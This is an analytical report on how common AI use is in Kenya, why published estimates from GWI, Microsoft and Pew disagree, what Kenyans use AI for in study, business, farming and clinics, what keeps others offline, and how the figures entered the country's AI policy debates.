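In a survey published in June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. GWI's figure of 71.5% for the United States is compatible with that, because it also counts AI inside other products and leaves out people who are offline. Microsoft's estimate that 28.3% of working-age Americans used AI at all in the second half of 2025 is harder to reconcile with Pew's survey, because it is barely more than the share who told Pew they use a chatbot every day.

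Pew's figures cover all adults, including retired people, who use AI less, so its figures for working-age Americans would probably be even higher. Growth between the two periods may explain some of the difference, and some people in Pew's survey may have exaggerated how much they use AI. Even so, Microsoft probably misses a substantial part of American chatbot use.

If Microsoft missed the same proportion of users in Kenya, the share of working-age Kenyans who use chatbots would be about 15% instead of 8.7%. The shortfall could be larger, because Microsoft has to infer most phone use in Kenya from a small number of computers. It could also be smaller, because Microsoft's method of estimating computer ownership raises its figures in countries with few computers.

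### Age, sex, education and place

In Pew's survey, 14% of Kenyan adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 10% of those aged 35 to 49 and 7% of those aged 50 and over. The oldest group was also less likely to answer the question. Among Britons aged 50 and over, the share was 27%, almost twice that of Kenyans under 35. Like GWI's own age figures, this suggests that Kenya's young population does not explain its lead.

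In the official household survey, Kenyans aged 25 to 34 were more likely to be online than any other age group. For AI use to be as common among all 15- to 24-year-olds as among all 25- to 34-year-olds, the younger group's internet users would have to be 27% more likely to use AI than the older group's. They may well be keener, but many secondary school pupils have no phone of their own.

In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In about half the countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about it. In every country, including Kenya, people who were online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot than people who went online less.

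Internet access limits how much different groups of Kenyans can use AI. In the household survey, people with higher education were more than five times as likely to use the internet as those who had completed only primary or junior secondary school. Chatbot use would differ by the same ratio even if every internet user in both groups used a chatbot. The gap between cities and rural areas was smaller but still large, with city dwellers about twice as likely to be online. AI use would therefore be about twice as common in cities even if urban and rural internet users were equally likely to use it.

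## What do Kenyans use AI for, and what keeps others from using it?

Kenyans use AI to study, write at work, run small businesses, grow crops and check diagnoses. Participants in studies of these uses tend to be well educated. The two randomised trials with published results, one on business advice and one in clinics, found no clear benefit on average. Many other Kenyans can't use AI because they are offline, and the price of a smartphone is a major reason.

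### Students and teachers

Some of the highest reported rates of AI use are at universities. In a survey by Stadi Analytics, a Nairobi research firm, 90% of students in higher education used AI regularly, according to The EastAfrican's *Alarm as AI replaces studying for Kenyan university students* (2025). They used it to understand difficult concepts, save time, improve assignments, find ideas and proofread. Chatbots were the most popular tools, but students also used grammar checkers and translation apps. Use was most common among final-year students and in subjects such as business, law and medicine, and least common in agriculture, education and engineering.

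Of the students who used AI, 84% reported doing better academically, though this is their own impression, not a comparison of grades. More than 42% largely agreed that AI significantly reduces critical thinking. Over 10% could not remember what was in the assignments they had submitted, because AI had done all the work.

A survey by Chegg.org found a lower rate, with 63% of Kenyan university students using generative AI for their studies, according to the newspaper Nation. The two surveys asked about different things, and The EastAfrican does not report how many students Stadi questioned or how it chose them. Neither result contradicts GWI's 97.5%, because both surveys could have left out a student who used AI only once last month or only outside her studies. But students should be among the keenest AI users in the country, so it would be surprising if internet users in general were more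 likely to use it.

Kenya is short of nearly 100,000 teachers, and some teachers use AI to help with their work. Privacy International's *Kenya’s solution to teacher shortage*, a summary of an article from the news site Rest of World, describes teachers writing lesson plans with Kalasik, which runs on OpenAI's models. This leaves them more time for their pupils, but it is not known whether the pupils learn more. J-PAL's *An AI-powered Structured Pedagogy Program’s Impact on Student Learning and Teacher Productivity* describes a pilot of another classroom tool, from EIDU, but the randomised evaluation that would measure learning has not yet been carried out.

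### Office work and small businesses

In September 2026, Capital FM described people in banks, insurance companies, newsrooms and small businesses using AI to write, translate, analyse information, make images and help with coding. James Turuthi, who chairs an association of Kenyan technology companies, told the station that only about one in ten organisations develop AI in-house. Most of the others rely on outside suppliers or on AI built into software they already have.

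*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports interviews with 27 people at 21 small firms in Kenya and Nigeria, 18 of them in Kenya. Twenty-one of the 27 people dealt directly with clients. The interviews took place in 2023 and included only people who had recently used generative AI at work, so they can't show how common such use is.

The evidence on whether AI helps small businesses is better. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The latest version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, is in *Management Science*. They randomly gave 322 entrepreneurs an AI assistant on WhatsApp, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the other 318 business training guides from the International Labour Organization. Both groups reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit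 three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards.

The entrepreneurs sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran businesses such as internet cafés. One coffee vendor asked the assistant how to politely refuse credit to customers who did not pay afterwards. Another entrepreneur asked what to know before opening a photocopy shop.

On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it. Those above the median may have done over 15% better with it. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss, below the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.09 for the gain.

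Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker businesses more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. This could lower revenue or raise costs without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger businesses tended to pick advice that suited their circumstances.

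GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might offer fewer bad ideas, but an owner would still have to choose among its suggestions. The experiment also covered only about two and a half months, too short to detect slower effects.

The participants were not typical Kenyans. Their average age was 26, and 53% had completed college. In mid-2023, 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, a high rate for a tool less than a year old. Some educated young Kenyans were therefore keen users well before GWI's ranking.

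### Farm advice

Kenya has fewer than one agricultural adviser per 1,000 farmers, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), and several organisations now offer advice by chatbot. One of them, the non-profit Digital Green, offers Farmer.Chat, an app that answers questions by text, voice or picture.

For the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the research company 60 Decibels worked with Digital Green to interview 450 Kenyan farmers by phone in July and August 2025. It chose them at random from a database of people who had used the Farmer.Chat app since January. Of these farmers, 96% said the app's advice had improved the way they farmed.

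60 Decibels also checked some of the answers against the app's records, which few studies of AI use do. Interviewers, who had not seen the app's advice, asked farmers about their last question to the app and what they had done as a result. About two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted. The researchers later compared these actions with the app's advice and found that 49% matched it completely or partly. So roughly a third of the farmers did something that at least partly matched the last answer they got. That is respectable for a single question, but much less striking than the 96%.

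The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the farmers would have done without the app. A randomised trial registered in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) may show this by comparing farmers with and without Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County. The trial runs until March 2027.

Farmer.Chat's users are also unusually well educated. In the survey, 51% had attended a university, polytechnic or similar institution, and 72% were men. Even an app for small farmers seems to reach mostly people who are likely to be online anyway.

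Virtual Agronomist, another service, gives fertiliser advice through WhatsApp. iAfrica reported that a rice farmer in central Kenya increased his harvest from 63 to 113 bags per hectare over three years of using it. One farmer's account doesn't show how much of the increase came from the advice rather than from better weather or more fertiliser.

### Clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma instead of a doctor's degree. AI Consult runs inside the clinic's record system, reads the notes as the officer types them, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

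Two studies tested the tool. The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The researchers worked for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

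The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial. It assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. It mainly measured how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw percentages are hard to compare because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For instance, one clinic saw 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

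As in the first study, the notes were better with AI and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the tool prompts clinicians about their notes, so some of the improvement could be in record-keeping rather than care. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement and made a small benefit hard to detect.

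Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases. The tool may matter a great deal in individual cases. One clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026).

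### AI that customers may not notice

Patients at Penda clinics and many customers of Kenyan companies are exposed to AI, and may benefit from it, without choosing to use it. Safaricom, the country's main mobile operator, uses AI in customer care for its mobile money service M-Pesa and to detect fraud, according to Capital FM. Other firms use it for credit scoring. Many companies are still running pilots, so it is unclear how many customers this affects.

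This kind of AI can matter more to a person than a chatbot does, since it may determine whether she gets a loan. But it doesn't support the claim that 97.5% of online Kenyans use AI, because people can only report what they notice. The table shows which of five people would probably count as AI users under each headline figure.

| Person | GWI's survey | Microsoft's data |
|---|---|---|
| A student who opens ChatGPT on her own Windows laptop | Counts | Counts |
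| A farmer who asks a WhatsApp chatbot about fertiliser | Counts if he knows it is AI | Does not count |
| A clinical officer who uses AI Consult | Counts if she thinks of it as an AI tool | Does not count |
| A patient whose notes AI Consult checks | Does not count | Does not count |
| An M-Pesa customer whose payment passes a fraud check | Does not count | Does not count |

The second and third rows describe deliberate use of generative AI that Microsoft's list of 19 tools leaves out. WhatsApp services suit a country where nearly everyone goes online by phone, so this undercount may be larger in Kenya than in richer countries.

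### Why might online Kenyans use AI so much?

GWI's age figures show that Kenya's young population, usually the first explanation given for its high ranking, does not explain the lead alone. Young Kenyans are more likely to be online, though. In the spring of 2026, 74% of those aged 18 to 24 used the internet, compared with 57% overall, according to Communications Authority figures in Capital FM's *Kenya’s Connectivity is Powering the Technology Shifts Shaping Our Digital Future* (2026).

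Monayo calls Kenya's "mobile-first culture" a main reason AI use has grown, citing the very high share of internet users with smartphones. Smartphones explain how Kenyans reach AI, but not why they would use it more than people in other countries where most internet users also have them.

English is a more convincing reason. Chatbots work well in English, which educated Kenyans use for study and office work. But GWI surveys Kenyans only in English, so its results can't show whether English speakers use AI more than other Kenyans do.

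Online work may also contribute, because freelancers who write, translate or code have obvious uses for a chatbot. This explanation has the least evidence, since none of the surveys of AI use in Kenya reports figures for freelancers.

Kenyans may also use AI because the country has too few teachers and farm advisers, and a chatbot is cheap and always available. In the Farmer.Chat survey, 87% of farmers said they could not easily find a good alternative. They had all chosen to use the app, so they may value it more than other farmers would, but their answers are at least direct evidence from Kenyans about why they use AI.

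### Are 60% of people within network range offline?

According to Monayo, Stephen Isaboke, the principal secretary for broadcasting, said that 60% of people within network range remain offline because of limited digital skills and the cost of devices. Monayo gives no source for the figure. It matches a projection in *Driving digital transformation of the economy in Kenya* (2024), a report by GSMA, the association of mobile operators. GSMA estimated that in 2023, 35% of Kenyans were online, 64% had coverage but did not use the internet, and 1% had no coverage. It projected that the 64% would fall to 60% by 2025 if the government carried out reforms.

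The estimate that 60% are offline is plausible and roughly fits the official 2024 household survey, but both figures include children. The Communications Authority later put the share online at 57%, or 18.8 million users. That implies a total of about 33 million people, roughly Kenya's adult population, so about 43% of adults are offline. This is a better estimate than 60% of the share of potential AI users who lack internet access.

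Worldwide, 38% of people have coverage but do not use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Kenya has good networks, but by that measure an unusually large number of people do not use them.

### What a phone and data cost

In Kenyan cities, 68% of adults use mobile internet, 27% know about it but do not use it, and 6% have never heard of it, according to a GSMA study reported in Business Daily's *Phone, data costs limit Kenyans from full digital participation*. Phone prices are a major barrier for those who know about it but do not use it, while data prices limit how much people already online use it. GSMA Intelligence's *Accelerating Smartphone Adoption in Africa* (2026), which draws on surveys in Kenya and seven other countries, identifies affordability as the main reason relatively few Africans have smartphones.

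The example below assumes round prices of 10,000 Kenyan shillings (KSh) for an entry-level smartphone and KSh 500 for a monthly data bundle. One buyer earns KSh 20,000 a month, close to the average profit of the entrepreneurs in the WhatsApp experiment before it began (KSh 19,550). The other earns KSh 10,000. The table also includes a $30 smartphone, the price that campaigners for cheaper phones in Africa are aiming for. That is KSh 3,900 at 130 shillings to the dollar.

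| Cost as a share of one month's income | Income of KSh 20,000 | Income of KSh 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone for KSh 10,000, paid at once | 50% | 100% |
| Phone for $30, paid at once | 20% | 39% |
| Data for one month | 2.5% | 5% |
| Data plus 1/24 of the KSh 10,000 phone | 4.6% | 9.2% |

Over two years, data costs more than the phone (KSh 12,000 against KSh 10,000). But the phone is the greater obstacle to getting online because buyers must pay for it all at once. Data is easier to afford because people can buy it in small amounts, but they lose access to AI when it runs out. Some Farmer.Chat users complained about this, including a 26-year-old woman whose trainers had told her the app would be free to use.

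Buying a phone in instalments solves part of the problem. Safaricom's financing programme had sold more than two million devices by May 2025, according to News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage*, and smartphone ownership on its network rose from 44% to 50%. Njaaga reports in *55pc of Kenyans using phone loans are first-time smartphone buyers* that more than half of customers on such plans are buying their first smartphone.

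Credit also makes phones more expensive. If instalments added 50% to the price in the example, the poorer buyer would spend 11% of her income on the phone and data for two years. Kihaki's *Bitter reality of how smartphone deals are leaving Kenyans in costly debts* describes the problems these deals can cause.

Phones may soon become less affordable because of rising costs, according to *Africa’s $30 smartphone goal is becoming harder to achieve* (Eleanya, 2026). Business Daily reports that one cause of the higher costs is a shortage of memory chips, because manufacturers are prioritising AI data centres. The growth of AI elsewhere may therefore make it harder for Kenyans to buy the phones they need to use it.

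In Kenya, 42% of women and 50% of men have a smartphone, according to GSMA figures quoted by 60 Decibels. This gap may be one reason why so few of the Farmer.Chat users in 60 Decibels' survey were women.

### Skills, electricity and language

Kenyan officials regularly name a lack of digital skills as a barrier alongside cost. John Tanui, the principal secretary for information technology, did so at an industry conference in 2025, Nation reported. It is hard to determine how many people stay offline mainly because they lack skills, since poverty, little schooling and living in a rural area tend to go together. The effect of poor access to electricity is difficult to isolate for the same reason. allAfrica's *Over Half of Kenyans Own a Mobile Phone* (2025) lists it among the barriers in its account of the official household survey. People without electricity at home can own a smartphone, but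 they have to charge it somewhere else.

Language is a barrier mainly for people who are already online or about to be. Government officials have acknowledged a "linguistic blindspot" in AI from abroad, according to Capital FM, and researchers have found that digital datasets contain little text in many of Kenya's indigenous languages. Swahili is better served than the smaller languages, and Turuthi lists transcription and translation between English and Swahili among the uses of AI that already work.

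Even in a familiar language, the answers can be too difficult. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* cites a 60 Decibels survey of more than 800 farmers who had tried early AI advisers in Kenya and Bihar, India. A third of them did not find the information easy to understand, and farmers with less education had more trouble. In the Farmer.Chat survey, 12% of users asked for simpler language, although half of them had been through higher education. The World Internet Conference (2026) interviewed a farmer about PlantVillage+, an app that identifies crop diseases. The farmer wanted a version that worked offline and in local languages, because many farmers have had little schooling.

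## How have the figures been used in Kenya?

Kenyan officials and journalists have mostly used the 97.5% figure. News stories usually kept the words "internet users" or "online adults", but the headlines presented the figure as a ranking of the whole country. People have since cited the ranking to argue for building data centres and to introduce warnings about relying too much on machines. There is no clear sign that either figure led to a government decision.

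### From the report to the headlines

The table compares four news stories and a newspaper column, Chesang (2026), in *Kenya tops the world in AI*.

| | Whom the 97.5% describes | Period of use | Date of the survey | Microsoft's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabiswa, 1 May | Internet users aged 16 and above | "Each month" | Not given | Not mentioned |
| ITWeb Africa, 13 August | Online adults | Past month | "Into 2026" | Not mentioned |
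| Capital FM, 13 August | Internet users aged 16 and above | Not given | Not given | Not mentioned |
| Capital FM, 17 August | "Respondents aged 16 and above" | Previous month | Not given | Not mentioned |
| Chesang, 2 September | Internet users aged 16 and above | Past month | Not given | Not mentioned |

None of the five wrote that 97.5% of all Kenyans use AI. Capital FM's second story came closest because it left out the word "internet", so a reader who did not know that GWI surveys only internet users could take the story's "respondents" for a sample of all Kenyan adults.

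The headlines were less precise. Capital FM and ITWeb Africa announced that Kenya ranked first or topped the rankings for AI usage. In Chesang's headline, which omitted "usage", Kenya "tops the world in AI". ITWeb Africa's first sentence called Kenya the "most active nation" for AI adoption, although GWI's figure measures how many people used AI, not how much they used it. The same article makes that distinction near the end.

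Small changes in wording also made AI use sound more habitual than GWI's figure shows. The figure covers one month, but Nabiswa wrote "each month" and Capital FM's first story just said "use AI". Nabiswa also wrote of people "engaging with AI platforms", which sounds like chatbots. Of the five, only ITWeb Africa mentioned AI built into products such as Microsoft Office, in describing the worldwide total.

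Without a survey date, readers could mistake an old figure for a new one. Chesang wrote in a September column in The Standard that the ranking had made headlines "this week", but the newspaper had reported the 97.5% four months earlier. Whitehead's story of 14 August, which had both figures in its headline, remains the exception among the Kenyan coverage of the ranking.

The older figure of 42.1% for ChatGPT was also still circulating, sometimes described differently. In *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, an article for the African technology policy group CIPESA, Kambua gave it as the share of internet users who use "AI-powered technologies". Khusoko correctly described it as ChatGPT use but attributed it to a 2026 report, although Kanali had reported it in July 2025. Someone who read Kambua's article and then the August headlines could easily conclude that AI use in Kenya had more than doubled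 in a few months.

A much lower estimate appeared in The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, which covers a meeting at Daystar University about the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI. The article says AI adoption across Africa, Asia and Latin America remains below 10%. That is too sweeping, since Microsoft estimates adoption at 23.1% in South Africa and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. But it is much closer to Microsoft's estimate for Kenya than to GWI's. The article does not mention that the same newspaper had reported 97.5%.

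### What officials and commentators concluded

At his briefing on 30 April, Philip Thigo, the technology envoy, used the ranking to argue that Kenyans were using AI tools more than people in many rich countries, so the country "should now be looking towards building more data centres" to handle its own data.

The 97.5% is weak support for this. A data centre's owners need to know how much computing their customers will buy, but the survey figure counts people who tried AI once as well as daily users. GWI's figure implies about 21.5 million users in Kenya and Microsoft's about 2.8 million, so estimates of demand could differ nearly eightfold, even before accounting for how often people use AI. Local data centres would not necessarily handle the data either. Byaruhanga points out in *Kenya Doesn’t Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* that the popular chatbots run on computers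 owned by foreign companies. Those companies decide where to process Kenyans' questions.

Thigo was more careful in an interview with Capital FM on 17 August. He warned that the ranking did not mean Kenya had the most AI users of any country. But Capital FM made another mistake in summarising his explanation, writing that the figure "reflects usage relative to population". The figure is relative to internet users, not population, and the difference is large in Kenya.

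His message about jobs had also changed. In April he told people who thought AI was stealing jobs that this was "not the case at all", and forecast 133 million new jobs against 75 million lost. In August he said, "The reality is jobs will be lost", and that workers who did not learn to use AI would be displaced. Both statements can be true, because some jobs can disappear even when the total grows, but the emphasis is very different. The usage figures don't help to settle how AI will affect jobs, because both companies would count a clerk who uses a chatbot every day in the same way whether she is getting more done or is about to lose her job.

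Thigo called talent Kenya's greatest opportunity, provided that skilled people build products that create economic value. He wanted more local investment, since much of the money comes from abroad. He also suggested that businesses in sectors such as agriculture share computing facilities to lower their costs, a more modest proposal than his April call for more data centres.

He also named three risks: loss of human agency, harm to children, and the exclusion of people who cannot get skills or digital tools quickly enough. According to Capital FM, he urged Kenyans to examine how they use AI instead of focusing only on the high adoption rate. GWI's headline figure does not measure how people use AI.

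Chesang's column criticises the celebration. It contrasts the ranking with a plan by Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, for a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would run on liquefied natural gas from an offshore system instead of the national grid. Chesang objects that nobody has explained where the fresh water for cooling would come from, and wants Kenya to set rules on water, noise and environmental review before construction starts. The column adds that Kenya's reserve generating capacity fell from 21% in January to 3.3%.

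The question about water is worth answering, but it has little to do with the ranking. The data centre would need the same amount of water whether 8.7% or 97.5% of Kenyans used AI, and its customers could be anywhere. Chesang offers no evidence that Kenyan demand for AI prompted the proposal.

Byaruhanga criticises the 42.1% figure more directly, arguing that it measures Kenyans' consumption of AI built elsewhere rather than Kenya's ability to build it. The same criticism applies to the 97.5%. Capital FM's *AI revolution or hype* similarly describes the country as largely a consumer of AI. Even if GWI's figure is exactly right, a high ranking for use is not evidence that Kenya is becoming a leading AI producer.

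### The draft policy and the AI Bill

Kenya's plans for governing AI predate both figures. The government launched a national AI strategy in March 2025. The strategy called for a policy first and an AI law later, as the technology matured in Kenya, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet created a standing committee to coordinate the work on AI governance.

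The policy is the draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, 2026. The ministry responsible for information technology opened it for comments on 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and gave the public two weeks to respond. As ITWeb Africa and CIPIT describe it, the draft proposes:

- a national steering committee, and a council set up by law to regulate AI
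- a Kenya AI Safety Institute, which would test AI systems and classify their risks
- a public registry
- a programme to develop AI that works in African languages, including by voice

Existing regulators, ministries and county governments would apply the policy in their own areas. The policy also covers technologies such as blockchain and robotics if they meet at least two of four tests, which Khusoko lists as rapid change, potential to combine with other technologies, gaps in existing law, and unresolved risks.

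Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, reported that Kenya's draft AI policy combines new safeguards for citizens' data with plans for wider use of AI in banking, healthcare, education, farming and public services. The draft also covers computing infrastructure and connectivity, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at the firm Bowmans, expect much of the regulation to come through changes to existing laws (*Kenya’s AI governance framework continues to take shape*).

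Comments closed on 4 August, and ITWeb Africa expected the Cabinet to consider the policy next. The policy was apparently still unfinished in early December, when a Senate committee advised holding off on AI legislation until it was ready. The Standard's undated article on the Daystar meeting quotes an official who expected public participation to begin only after the ministry's leaders had approved the draft. Either the meeting took place before July or the government plans another round of comments.

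The legislation is the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. It would regulate AI and create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Talk Africa reports that it would ban AI systems with unacceptable risks and set strict rules for high-risk uses, such as those in healthcare and elections. It would also require assessments of how AI affects workers.

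The Bill has stalled. In October, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a committee feared the Bill's penalties and compliance rules would stifle innovation. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported the recommendation to wait, which may be the same decision. Mzalendo's page tracking the Bill, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), lists no recorded vote, and a committee's recommendation is not a vote of the Senate.

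The Bill was published on 19 February, before either headline figure appeared, so the published text cannot cite them. The draft policy came later and could have cited both, but neither figure appears in the ministry's public notice, *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or in CIPIT's account of the draft. ITWeb Africa wrote that the high adoption rate "aligns with" the government's push to formalise the sector, which does not mean that the rate caused the push.

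A news story on the Bill suggests a closer connection to Microsoft's previous figure. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* cites the 8.1% as a sign that AI use is rising, then introduces Nyamu's proposals with "As such". The connection may be the reporter's own, because the purposes given in the Bill digest, such as protecting human rights and personal data, would apply at almost any level of use. The story also shows that similar figures can give different impressions, since it used 8.1% as evidence of growing use and the slightly higher 8.7% later made Kenya look far behind.

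### Training with Microsoft

In June, the government also expanded a partnership with Microsoft, the company behind the lower figure, to offer training in AI and digital skills in all 47 counties, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training*. Other technology organisations are taking part.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in a low figure, because it strengthens the case for training people to use products like Microsoft's. But this is not evidence that Microsoft made Kenya's figure low on purpose, since it uses the same general method for other countries. The expansion came about six weeks after the 8.7% figure appeared, but the timing alone does not show that the figure prompted the expansion.

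Neither headline figure would be a good way to judge the programme. Microsoft's figure would rise by one percentage point only if about 320,000 more people used AI, and it could easily miss new users who have only a phone. GWI's figure has almost no room to rise, and it would miss the programme's effect on people who stay offline. The organisers would learn more by asking participants before the training and some months later whether they use AI and what for.

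### Protecting users or extending access?

Someone who knew only the 97.5% figure might conclude that nearly everyone already uses AI and that the government should concentrate on protecting users, while the 8.7% figure alone might suggest that most people are missing out and that the priority is affordable phones, internet access and training.

CIPESA makes the most detailed case for protection in its response to the ministry's draft, which Kambua (2026) sets out in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. CIPESA wants mandatory human rights assessments for high-risk systems and a regulator that can audit companies and enforce the rules. It also asks for clear liability when AI harms someone, protection for the workers who label data and moderate content, and independent checks on how much energy and water AI uses. Kambua adds that the draft promises a new AI law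 without acknowledging the Bill already before the Senate.

The case for protection does not depend on the 97.5% figure. It would be much the same if Microsoft's figure were exactly right, because an AI system can unfairly refuse a loan to someone who has never used a chatbot.

The case for widening access can also be made without the 8.7% figure. Talk Africa followed its report of the 97.5% with Stephen Isaboke's warning that most people within network range are offline, and the figure and the warning can both be true. Thigo argues for both protecting users and widening access, since his three risks include harm to children who use AI and the exclusion of people who can't.

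The two aims compete mainly for money and officials' time. Kihaki writes in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated budget for AI.
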